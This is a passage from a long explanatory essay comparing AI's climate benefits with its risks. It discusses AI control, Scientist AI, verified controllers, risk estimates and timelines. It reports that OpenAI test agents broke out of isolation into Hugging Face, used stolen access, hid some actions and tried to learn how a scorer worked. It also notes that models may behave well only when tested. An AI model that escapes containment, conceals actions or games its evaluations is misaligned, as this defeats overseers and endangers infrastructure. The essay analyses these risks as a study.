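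But we can't conclude from this that the agents would have stopped short of worse harm. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation wouldn't cover that question or how training had produced the behaviour. An agent could also do serious damage without any ambition to rule. If it broke into a power company to improve its score on a test, customers could lose electricity.

The published introduction to Christiano's lectures says the hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. Two main escalations were missing, because the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. These differences are very large, but the comparison is useful because it identifies what would have to change for a similar hack to become a takeover attempt. The agents had already coordinated in large numbers, used stolen access and hidden some of their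 actions.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". It was a warning about poorly guarded agents, but it is weaker evidence about well-monitored ones.

### How far has alignment come?

Some researchers have become much less worried. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer reports both changes of mind, which came before the Hugging Face incident.

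They have several reasons for optimism. Models understand human values better than many researchers expected. Progress has also been gradual, so developers can test each model, learn from its failures and improve the next one. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail at alignment many times and still recover. Researchers can also create misbehaving models to study, and use weaker but trustworthy AI to monitor stronger AI. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, told Transformer that basic methods for such oversight had worked better than he expected.

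But most of this evidence comes from systems that people can still check. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He thinks they won't do so without regulation.

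Christiano is more pessimistic about the present course. He thinks that none of the available fixes is reliable yet, and that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover about 50% likely. He says this is a subjective judgment, because there is no model or track record from which to calculate the probability.

The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. OpenAI found that similar rule-breaking became more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved, and that training had reinforced some of it, much as Christiano's argument predicts. But the incident was not fatal, OpenAI found specific safeguards that would have helped, and it put its largest planned training run on hold while it worked on safety. Garriga-Alonso has this kind of learning from mistakes in mind. It works only if people notice the failures and can recover from them, and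 OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

The optimists seem right that alignment has gone better than many people feared, but they haven't shown that current methods will work on superintelligence. It also matters a great deal where developers make their mistakes, because a company can shut down a failed test and start again, but a country can't easily do that with its power supply, and nobody could do it with the atmosphere.

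Even an accident that people survived could set back climate work. Russell points out that from 1991 to 2010, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity at only about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. High costs also held nuclear power back, so the accidents don't explain the whole slowdown. But after an AI-caused blackout, a government might not distinguish carefully between the agent that caused it and a harmless program that forecasts the wind.

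## Can the climate benefits be had without the most dangerous systems?

Much of the conflict between climate work and AI safety would disappear if people could freely use programs like wind forecasting models while everyone held back highly capable, general-purpose agents. That requires a way to tell the two apart. Knowing that a system is used for climate work isn't enough, because the same power company may run both a wind forecasting model and an agent that could black out a city.

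### What makes a system dangerous?

Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, assess AI systems by their traits instead of their field of use. They call one cluster of traits "Property X", which includes pursuing goals, planning far ahead and understanding how to gain influence over events. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, "none/low" for Property X. Tesla's self-driving software gets the same rating because it plans only for driving and only a short way ahead. The 2023 version of ChatGPT gets low to medium. CICERO, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, gets medium, and Gato, a DeepMind model that can play video games and control a robot arm, gets high.

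These ratings are personal judgments, since Property X has no agreed definition or measure. Gato was never a threat because it wasn't very capable. Matteucci and colleagues think the danger comes from combining Property X with great capability, and they compare this to carbon emissions from electricity. A country that generates a lot of power harms the climate only if its plants emit carbon dioxide. It can reduce that harm by generating less, capturing the carbon or switching to cleaner plants. Similarly, people can limit AI's capabilities, solve alignment, or build capable systems with little of Property X.

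Such judgments can go out of date quickly, as the rating of ChatGPT shows. Developers can give a language model tools and let it pursue a goal for hours, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A regulator would therefore have to rate the whole system, including its tools and permissions, and rate it again whenever someone connected it to something new.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. It claims that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has all three, so removing any one would prevent most of that risk. The main proposals for safer AI differ in which part they remove or limit. Narrow tools have limited knowledge, Bengio's "Scientist AI" has no goals and can only answer questions, and verified systems can act only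 within mathematically checked limits.

### Narrow scientific tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prohibit those systems and encourage nearly everything else. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one task, and a chatbot that only answers questions lacks autonomy even if it knows a great deal about many subjects. He would make companies liable for any harm from a system that combined all three traits, even if they had been careful, while companies whose systems lacked at least one would face only the usual liability for negligence.

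By this test, a hurricane model is safe to build because it is narrow and doesn't act. So is a program that searches for battery materials and gives chemists a list. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, says that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because we already have human ones who could use better tools. It also suggests combining several limited programs under human supervision. One might propose compounds, another simulate them and a third estimate their cost.

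Aguirre thinks we "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without AGI. He admits that some medical cures would take longer, which he calls a real drawback, but he doesn't estimate how much longer. Fusion and cheap carbon removal would presumably be delayed too. Matteucci and colleagues expect systems low in Property X to speed up work on any problem where people have already made progress, such as materials, food production and fusion. They say the restrictions would hurt most in areas such as long-term strategic planning and autonomous scientific discovery. The loss of autonomous discovery matters a lot here because Altman and Amodei are hoping for it.

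### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to build AI that has broad intelligence but no goals. In their Scientist AI, a world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it should have difficulty carrying out a plan.

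The system would not commit to a single theory. It would weight each theory by how well it predicts the data and by how simple it is, roughly as follows:

weight of theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

A theory that needs ten extra bits to write down starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty would also help keep out theories with a hidden agenda, since instructions for pursuing one would make a theory longer without improving its predictions. They add that this threat needs more research.

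Suppose a company wants to release a microbe that reduces methane from rice fields, but only if the chance that it will damage wild wetlands is no more than 1 percent. Two theories explain the laboratory results equally well. Under one, the chance of damage is 20 percent, and under the other it is 0.1 percent. A system that had settled on the second theory would approve the release. The Scientist AI would average the two and report a risk of about 10 percent, so the release would not go ahead.

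The same method can choose experiments. If two theories give different explanations for why a battery wears out, the most useful test is one where they predict different results. The system can find that test by calculating how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. It can do this without having the goal of making a better battery. Chemists then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

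Nobody has built a full Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried the main training methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small neural network to write, and have yet to show whether the methods scale up. They add that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and then carrying out the answers. To prevent this, they propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger. They also propose laws and treaties, because they don't think technical measures alone would be enough.

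Two safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail independently. If each misses one dangerous request in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But copies of the same system could easily miss the same requests. If the second copy missed a tenth of the requests the first missed, one dangerous request in 10,000 would get through, a hundred times as many.

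### Checking an agent against a mathematical model

Some climate work needs a system that acts on its own, because engineers can't approve every adjustment to a million car chargers. For such cases, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people write a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world (the world model) and another of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification). A third component, the verifier, would then have to show that the system meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

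For a power grid, the world model would include the lines, the batteries, the weather and customers' demand. The specification might require that no line carry more than its rated power and that voltage stay within set limits. If the verifier couldn't confirm that the AI controller would meet these requirements, a simpler backup controller would take over.

A proof can be extremely difficult to find but is often much easier to check. If we can show that a ball in a bowl always rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom, we know it won't escape, and we don't have to follow every possible path. Engineers studying a power grid or an aircraft look for a mathematical quantity that behaves like the ball's height. An AI system could find that quantity and a small, trusted program could check it, so we wouldn't have to trust the AI.

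A proof can still be useless if the model is wrong. A valid proof about how electricity flows would have missed the alarm fault in the 2003 blackout unless the model included the alarms. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes agents that would learn models with measurable errors and correct them as conditions change. If a proof gives a 0.1 percent chance of overload, but errors in the model could add as much as 1 percentage point, the chance could be as high as 1.1 percent. That upper limit would be useful, though it is much harder to calculate for a whole economy than for a grid.

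### What happened to the British programme?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million. It originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that provide those guarantees.

The programme is still running and is due to end in late 2027, but it has changed a lot. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the project. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, his successor Ammann writes that £18 million moved from the specialised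 AI to software tools for producing and checking proofs. She also says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme's practical work has mostly shifted from trying to show that safe AI can run physical infrastructure to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the agency cancelled a planned second funding round for physical systems such as power grids, although existing projects could finish. Energy dispatch and climate modelling remain on Ammann's list of possible uses. The cybersecurity work could still help the grid, since ARIA has considered building a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power and water systems use.

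PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one of the earlier projects, which aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Great Britain's grid. A central computer can't easily control so many devices, so the researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many small controllers learn by trial and error to work together. They say grid companies won't adopt this method without safety guarantees. When University of Oxford (2025) announced the funding, it said the aim was to give operators confidence in a safeguarded version. The main results since then are a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the grid's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by quickly reducing their power use. Both are useful, but neither is a certified controller running a real grid.

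Other research shows how much the meaning of "safe" can vary. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, a 2026 paper on charging electric cars, the learned controller reduced voltage violations by about 45 percent, which left more than half of them. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) keeps a group of buildings below a power limit on average. If the limit is 100 units and the buildings use 50 units for 23 hours and 150 for one hour, their average is only about 54, but the cable may have burned out during that hour.

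A stricter guarantee seems possible for some grid problems. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a 2025 method that decides which lines to connect and how much each generator should produce, and certifies that the result satisfies the critical safety limits. Grid operators should ask for this kind of evidence, and producing it doesn't require knowing how to align a superintelligence.

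### Won't agents replace the tools?

The best-known objection to tool AI comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons. First, a person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly will work faster and at lower cost. Second, agents will become more intelligent because they can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time, while a tool can learn only from what people give it.

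Supporters of restrictions largely accept the economic argument. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want narrow AI to flourish while a single international facility develops all advanced AI. They concede that safer designs carry a "safety tax", because internet access and more computing power make a system more useful and easier to sell. Without coordination, they expect unsafe systems to outcompete safer ones. The contrail trial, where dispatchers could ignore the software's plan, showed some of the same pressure.

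How much a human check slows the work depends on how long the rest of each step takes. If a laboratory experiment lasts 24 hours and a chemist spends an hour approving the next one, the work takes about 4 percent longer. If a computer simulation lasts one minute, an hour of review makes each step 61 times as long. Gwern's argument is therefore very strong for software and weaker for steel plants and fusion reactors. Batteries fall in between, because a program can simulate thousands of materials before anyone makes one.

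His argument is also stronger for autonomy than for generality. A grid controller has to act within seconds, so an agent will probably beat a tool that waits for permission. But the agent doesn't need to be able to write computer viruses or persuade voters. A utility could get most of the speed from a narrow agent that controls only batteries. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that several narrow systems could still collude.

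This answer doesn't remove the pressure to build general agents for other work. A company that wants to automate its offices won't settle for a less capable system just because it is good enough for climate work. With good climate tools, restricting general agents would sacrifice less, but companies might still ignore the restriction.

### Does the hardest research need general ability?

Narrow systems have done best where researchers had a clear target and plenty of data, as in predicting protein shapes and the weather. But a new energy technology may depend on someone noticing that an idea from one field solves a problem in another. A program trained only on bacterial genetics might have missed CRISPR's use in gene editing, as people did for decades.

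ARIA's decision to stop funding specialised AI is some evidence for this objection. Its new tools are for fleets of AI agents to use. Ammann says the programme doesn't need to trust these agents blindly, because the software will check their proofs. But she also says that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

A general system doesn't have to be an agent, however. Bengio and colleagues suggest building a general Scientist AI and using it to train narrow systems that have some of its skill but cover only one field. If that works, researchers could have broad scientific knowledge without giving a system broad goals or permissions. This is still a research plan, while general agents already exist. Someone who needs the best possible research assistant today will probably choose an agent, and there isn't yet enough evidence to know whether a system without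 goals would do nearly as well.

### Narrow systems that are still dangerous

Biology is the clearest exception to the idea that narrow systems are safe. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. The program did not make long-term plans or seek power, so it would presumably have scored close to zero on the scale used by Matteucci and colleagues.

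Matteucci and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that are dangerous mainly because of who uses them, so Property X is a reasonable measure of whether people might lose control of an AI but a poor measure of its total danger. Bengio and colleagues likewise acknowledge that someone could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons.

Removing a system's goals won't stop people from misusing it, so developers need to control who can use it and what data it is trained on. A model for designing drought-resistant wheat probably doesn't need detailed data on human viruses, so developers could leave that data out. They would also have to restrict who can download the most dangerous models, because users can remove the built-in protections. Companies that sell genetic material could screen their orders. Most climate tools don't design organisms and wouldn't need these rules.

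### How safe is safe enough?

The evidence we should demand depends on how much harm a system could do and whether people could undo it. The table applies this standard to five uses of AI, and its entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| System | Likely climate benefit | Worst plausible harm | Reversibility | Safety evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Better warnings and harvests, but few direct emission cuts | Many deaths after a missed storm, or widespread crop losses | People can replace the model quickly, but can't undo the deaths | Good results on past and live weather, including rare extremes, with a physics-based model as backup |
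| Grid optimiser | Moderate, by making room for more wind, solar and electric cars | A long blackout across a large region | Mostly reversible within days or weeks if the equipment survives | Certified limits at every moment, protective devices it can't override, and regular practice at running the grid without it |
| Autonomous laboratory | Possibly large, if it finds much better batteries or cheap proteins | A fire or toxic leak, or in biology the release of a dangerous organism | A leak is usually containable, but a spreading organism may not be | Physical containment, a fixed list of permitted experiments, and human approval for anything that can reproduce |
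| General research agent | Possibly large for discovery, smaller for construction | Major cyberattacks, help with weapons, or unsafe AI successors | Partly reversible, but people can't recall stolen software or a released weapon | Outside tests showing that containment and monitoring work even when many agents try to defeat them, including inside the company |
| Superintelligence directing climate policy | Unknown, perhaps very large | Human extinction or permanent loss of control | Irreversible | A well-tested theory of why it would stay safe, and a reliable way to overrule it, neither of which exists |

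Ordinary testing is nearly enough for the weather model, because forecasters see the results every day and still make the final decision. Testing is less adequate for systems further down the table, where failures are too harmful to rely on as a way to learn.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without needing help. They say we can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but the evidence for even this conclusion is rather weak. If the true rate were exactly one failure per million miles, the car would still have a 37 percent chance (e^(−1)) of driving that far without a failure. The chance would fall to 5 percent over about three million miles.

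The same calculation for a grid controller shows why proofs are useful. Suppose a country will accept one major failure every thousand years. Engineers would need about 3,000 years of failure-free operation to be 95 percent confident of meeting that standard. They could accumulate those years by running 300 similar grids for ten years, but only if the grids failed independently and conditions stayed the same. Simulations and certified limits can replace some of those years. We can't run 3,000 trials of a superintelligence and count the failures, because a failure might cause extinction.

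An advanced system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which makes a good test score less convincing. This is not a concern with a weather model, but the agents in July spent much of their effort trying to learn how a scorer worked. Before anyone gave a superintelligence authority over climate policy, we would need to understand why it behaved as it did, which is a much stricter requirement than passing a test.

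### How developers set the bar

AI companies generally link their precautions to what a model can do. If a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, an influential early example from 2023, were loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, level 2 covered systems with early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic had not yet fully defined the higher levels, and it has since revised the scheme.

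This approach suits climate work because the threshold depends on what the model can do, not on how the customer uses it. A hurricane model would fall far below level 3. A general model that could help build a weapon would need strong safeguards even if a utility had bought it to plan wind farms.

A safety case goes further than a threshold, because it is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to provide something similar. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that developers of powerful AI do the same, and that the case include numbers. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade as engineers came to understand bridges better. AI developers are still closer to the bridge engineers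 of the 1870s, since months of tests before ChatGPT's release did not stop users from getting round its protections within a day.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a serious gap in this system. Companies often focus their safeguards on when customers get access to a model, but the agents that broke in were still in an internal test. Any safety case for that test would have relied on the isolation that the agents broke. A good one would also have covered what would happen if the isolation failed, who would notice and how quickly they could stop the agents.

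ARIA's original plan depended partly on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk general models openly available, so that verified gatekeepers could become the normal way to use them. ARIA now says the rapid advance of AI has proved this wrong. Customers got powerful models without the mathematical guarantees that its programme was meant to develop.

A grid operator can still set a higher standard than the developer does. It can refuse to give an agent direct control of its switches, or let the agent act only through a verified controller. That would protect the operator's own grid but would not restrict copies of the same model running elsewhere.

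## Which danger is larger, and which comes first?

A grid operator can decide how much evidence to demand by considering the worst a system could do. Anyone deciding whether the world should hold back advanced AI also needs some idea of how likely the worst outcome from AI is, and whether it would come before or after the worst of the warming.

People often argue about which danger is larger without noticing that they are using different measures. One measure is expected harm this century, which counts every death and ruined harvest and weights uncertain harms by their probability. Another is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The roughly 60,000 heat deaths in Europe in the summer of 2022 count toward the first measure but not the second.

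Climate change has clearly done more harm so far. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Extreme weather already kills at least 50 people several times a year, though warming doesn't cause all of it.

### Putting numbers on the worst case

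The best-known comparison is in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. These are his own judgments after reviewing the evidence, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show only the right order of magnitude. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord also accepts that any of these threats could kill billions of people without ending humanity.

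In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated various risks, argued with one another and revised their answers. They could earn bonuses for persuading others. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster saw a 1 percent chance. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

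The tournament has no matching figure for human-made climate change, but a separate project does. The Forethought Foundation, a research group, asked the forecasting company Good Judgment to put 22 climate questions to its superforecasters. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* reports that they gave a 1 percent chance that humans will go extinct by 2100 and would not have done so without climate change, whether or not other causes were also needed. That includes extinction through a war that would not have started without the warming.

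The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on similar questions since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the group published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The group invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10 percent replied.

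| Who made the estimate | Outcome | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts on AI, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | No figure |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | No figure |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100, with climate change as a necessary cause | No figure | 1% |
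| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 10% | No figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No figure |

All the figures in the table are medians or single judgments. The AI researchers' mean was 18.3 percent, much higher than their median, because a minority of them gave very high numbers. Only Ord puts both dangers on the same scale. The institute's 2026 panel comes closest to a second comparison. If AI progress is rapid, its median expert gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause, and attributes about two-thirds of the danger to AI. The remaining third includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as the climate. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to roughly 30 percent.

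### Counting expected deaths

Climate change looks much larger when measured by expected deaths. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that extra heat would kill about 9 million people by 2100 if warming reached 2.4°C, and 83 million if it went just past 4°C. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, and a 1 percent chance to 83 million. By this count, AI is the greater danger if its chance of causing extinction this century is above about 0.1 percent in the cooler scenario, or about 1 percent in the hotter one.

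The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent falls inside that range, which makes the two dangers about equally deadly. The AI experts' estimate of 3 percent makes AI several times worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01 percent, which would make climate change far worse. Bressler's totals leave out famine, floods and war, and including them would raise the threshold.

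However, an average hides the fact that most of the climate deaths are close to certain, while the AI deaths probably won't happen at all. A health minister planning for the next decade has good reason to care more about the near-certain deaths. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction will care much more about AI, even if extinction is unlikely.

### How much are these numbers worth?

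These probabilities aren't measured frequencies, because there are no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI to count. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

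In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's own participants were less easily swayed by the format, but nobody had tested that.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a talk at Harvard, whose mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most. The tournament had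 a milder form of the same problem. About 42 percent of its experts, but only 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as an extinction risk.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't settle which estimate of AI risk is better. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had since been settled, and found that participants who did well on them were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did win. The experts did somewhat better on AI, at 8.6 percent. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6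 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured about 0.01 million.

A forecaster may give a low estimate because they expect governments to step in and prevent the disaster. If a government then cites that estimate as a reason not to step in, the forecast no longer applies.

These numbers are still informative because they come from people with different backgrounds and methods, and most put the risk from AI well above what anyone would accept from a power station. Bhattacharya and Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, call the mathematical basis of such odds unscientific but still think we should take the odds seriously. That seems about right. They are a reason for caution, but they can't support a calculation that depends on whether the risk is 3 percent or 10 percent.

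### Is climate catastrophe underestimated?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have neglected the worst climate scenarios. Researchers know much less about warming of 3°C or more than about warming of 1.5 or 2°C, though the higher range is quite possible. Kemp and colleagues think warming could lead to societal collapse or even extinction without directly killing everyone. For instance, several harvests might fail in the same year, and the hunger might drive people across borders and start a war. A society weakened like this would also struggle to recover from a pandemic or a volcanic eruption.

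The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" projects that, with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Those places would include parts of two countries with nuclear weapons.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that the literature has the opposite problem, because climate studies have relied heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), an update to Ord's book, concludes that climate risk is falling, because countries have made progress on emissions and scientists have narrowed the range of warming that a given amount of carbon dioxide could cause. The Good Judgment superforecasters expected crop yields to keep rising despite warming, although they also thought billions of deaths were possible.

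Kemp and colleagues asked for research and didn't offer a probability of their own, so their argument is a reason to be less confident in Ord's 1 in 1,000 but not a basis for a different number. The estimates also depend heavily on how we count indirect harm. If drought starts a nuclear war, the deaths could fall under war in Ord's table but would fall under climate in Good Judgment's question. That difference may explain much of the tenfold gap between Ord's 0.1 percent and Good Judgment's 1 percent.

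Good Judgment's figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate from the tournament's superforecasters, who gave a 1 percent chance of extinction from all causes together. For both groups to be right, climate change would have to be a necessary part of nearly every way humanity might die out, including most AI takeovers. More likely, people can't tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent on questions like these.

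### Is AI risk overestimated?

Some critics think the estimates of AI risk are too vague to count as science. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She is right that nobody can test a 10 percent chance of extinction, but people can test some of the claims behind that estimate, such as whether AI agents will break rules to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

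Others doubt that software is capable of killing everyone. The most common scenario involves an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, points out that the ingredients must be combined in the right order under the right conditions, and that a single mistake ruins the result. He says that if designing biology were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

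The economics blog Noahpinion urges readers to ignore biologists who make this argument. It says experts keep underestimating how quickly AI will master their field, because they assume that what's hard for people is hard for machines. The mathematical olympiad forecasts give that claim some support. But a virus has to work in living cells, so AI can't skip the experiments.

The same physical obstacles slow down AI's climate solutions, so it would be inconsistent to cite them against fusion but ignore them when discussing plagues. However, an attacker who got past the laboratory stage would face much less of the long construction phase that holds back clean energy, because a virus copies itself, whereas people have to build every solar panel.

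AI researchers are less focused on extinction than the median estimate of 10 percent suggests. In the December 2024 survey, 83 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are consistent with the 10 percent estimate, because people can worry most about likely harms and still think a rare one is possible.

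*Critical review of The Precipice* argues that Ord's estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are too high, and that accuracy matters because his thesis depends on our living in an unusually dangerous time. The exact number matters less for choosing between AI speed and AI safety, because a regulator should insist on strong safeguards whether the risk is 10 percent or 1 percent. Sceptics would have to show that the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000 before climate deaths clearly outweighed it, and doubts about one method of attack aren't enough to show that.

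Opinion among researchers may be moving the other way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, about a third wanted slower progress and an equal share wanted faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't say how much of the change is real.

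### When might advanced AI arrive?

The forecasts span several decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by advanced AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is at the early end of forecasts. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in late 2025 that around 2030 was more likely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a strong form of AGI has been about 2033, with a 25 percent chance by 2028 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. To qualify, a system would have to pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car.

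AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, the forecast was 2061. But a similar-sounding question, about when it would be possible to automate every occupation, got the answer 2098. The survey's organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the late end of AGI forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The panel's definition is demanding because a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth of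 every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

AI may arrive sooner than the panel expects. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that had reached just over three hours. That is only one benchmark, and progress on it doesn't guarantee progress in every office job.

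As Bengio points out, the danger could also come before AI has every human ability. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### When would the worst climate changes arrive?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. People may not notice when one is crossed. An ice sheet, for example, may be certain to melt long before anyone on the coast sees a difference.

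*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) estimates the warming threshold for each tipping point and how long each change would take. The last column assumes that the world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation and keeps warming by 0.25°C per decade.

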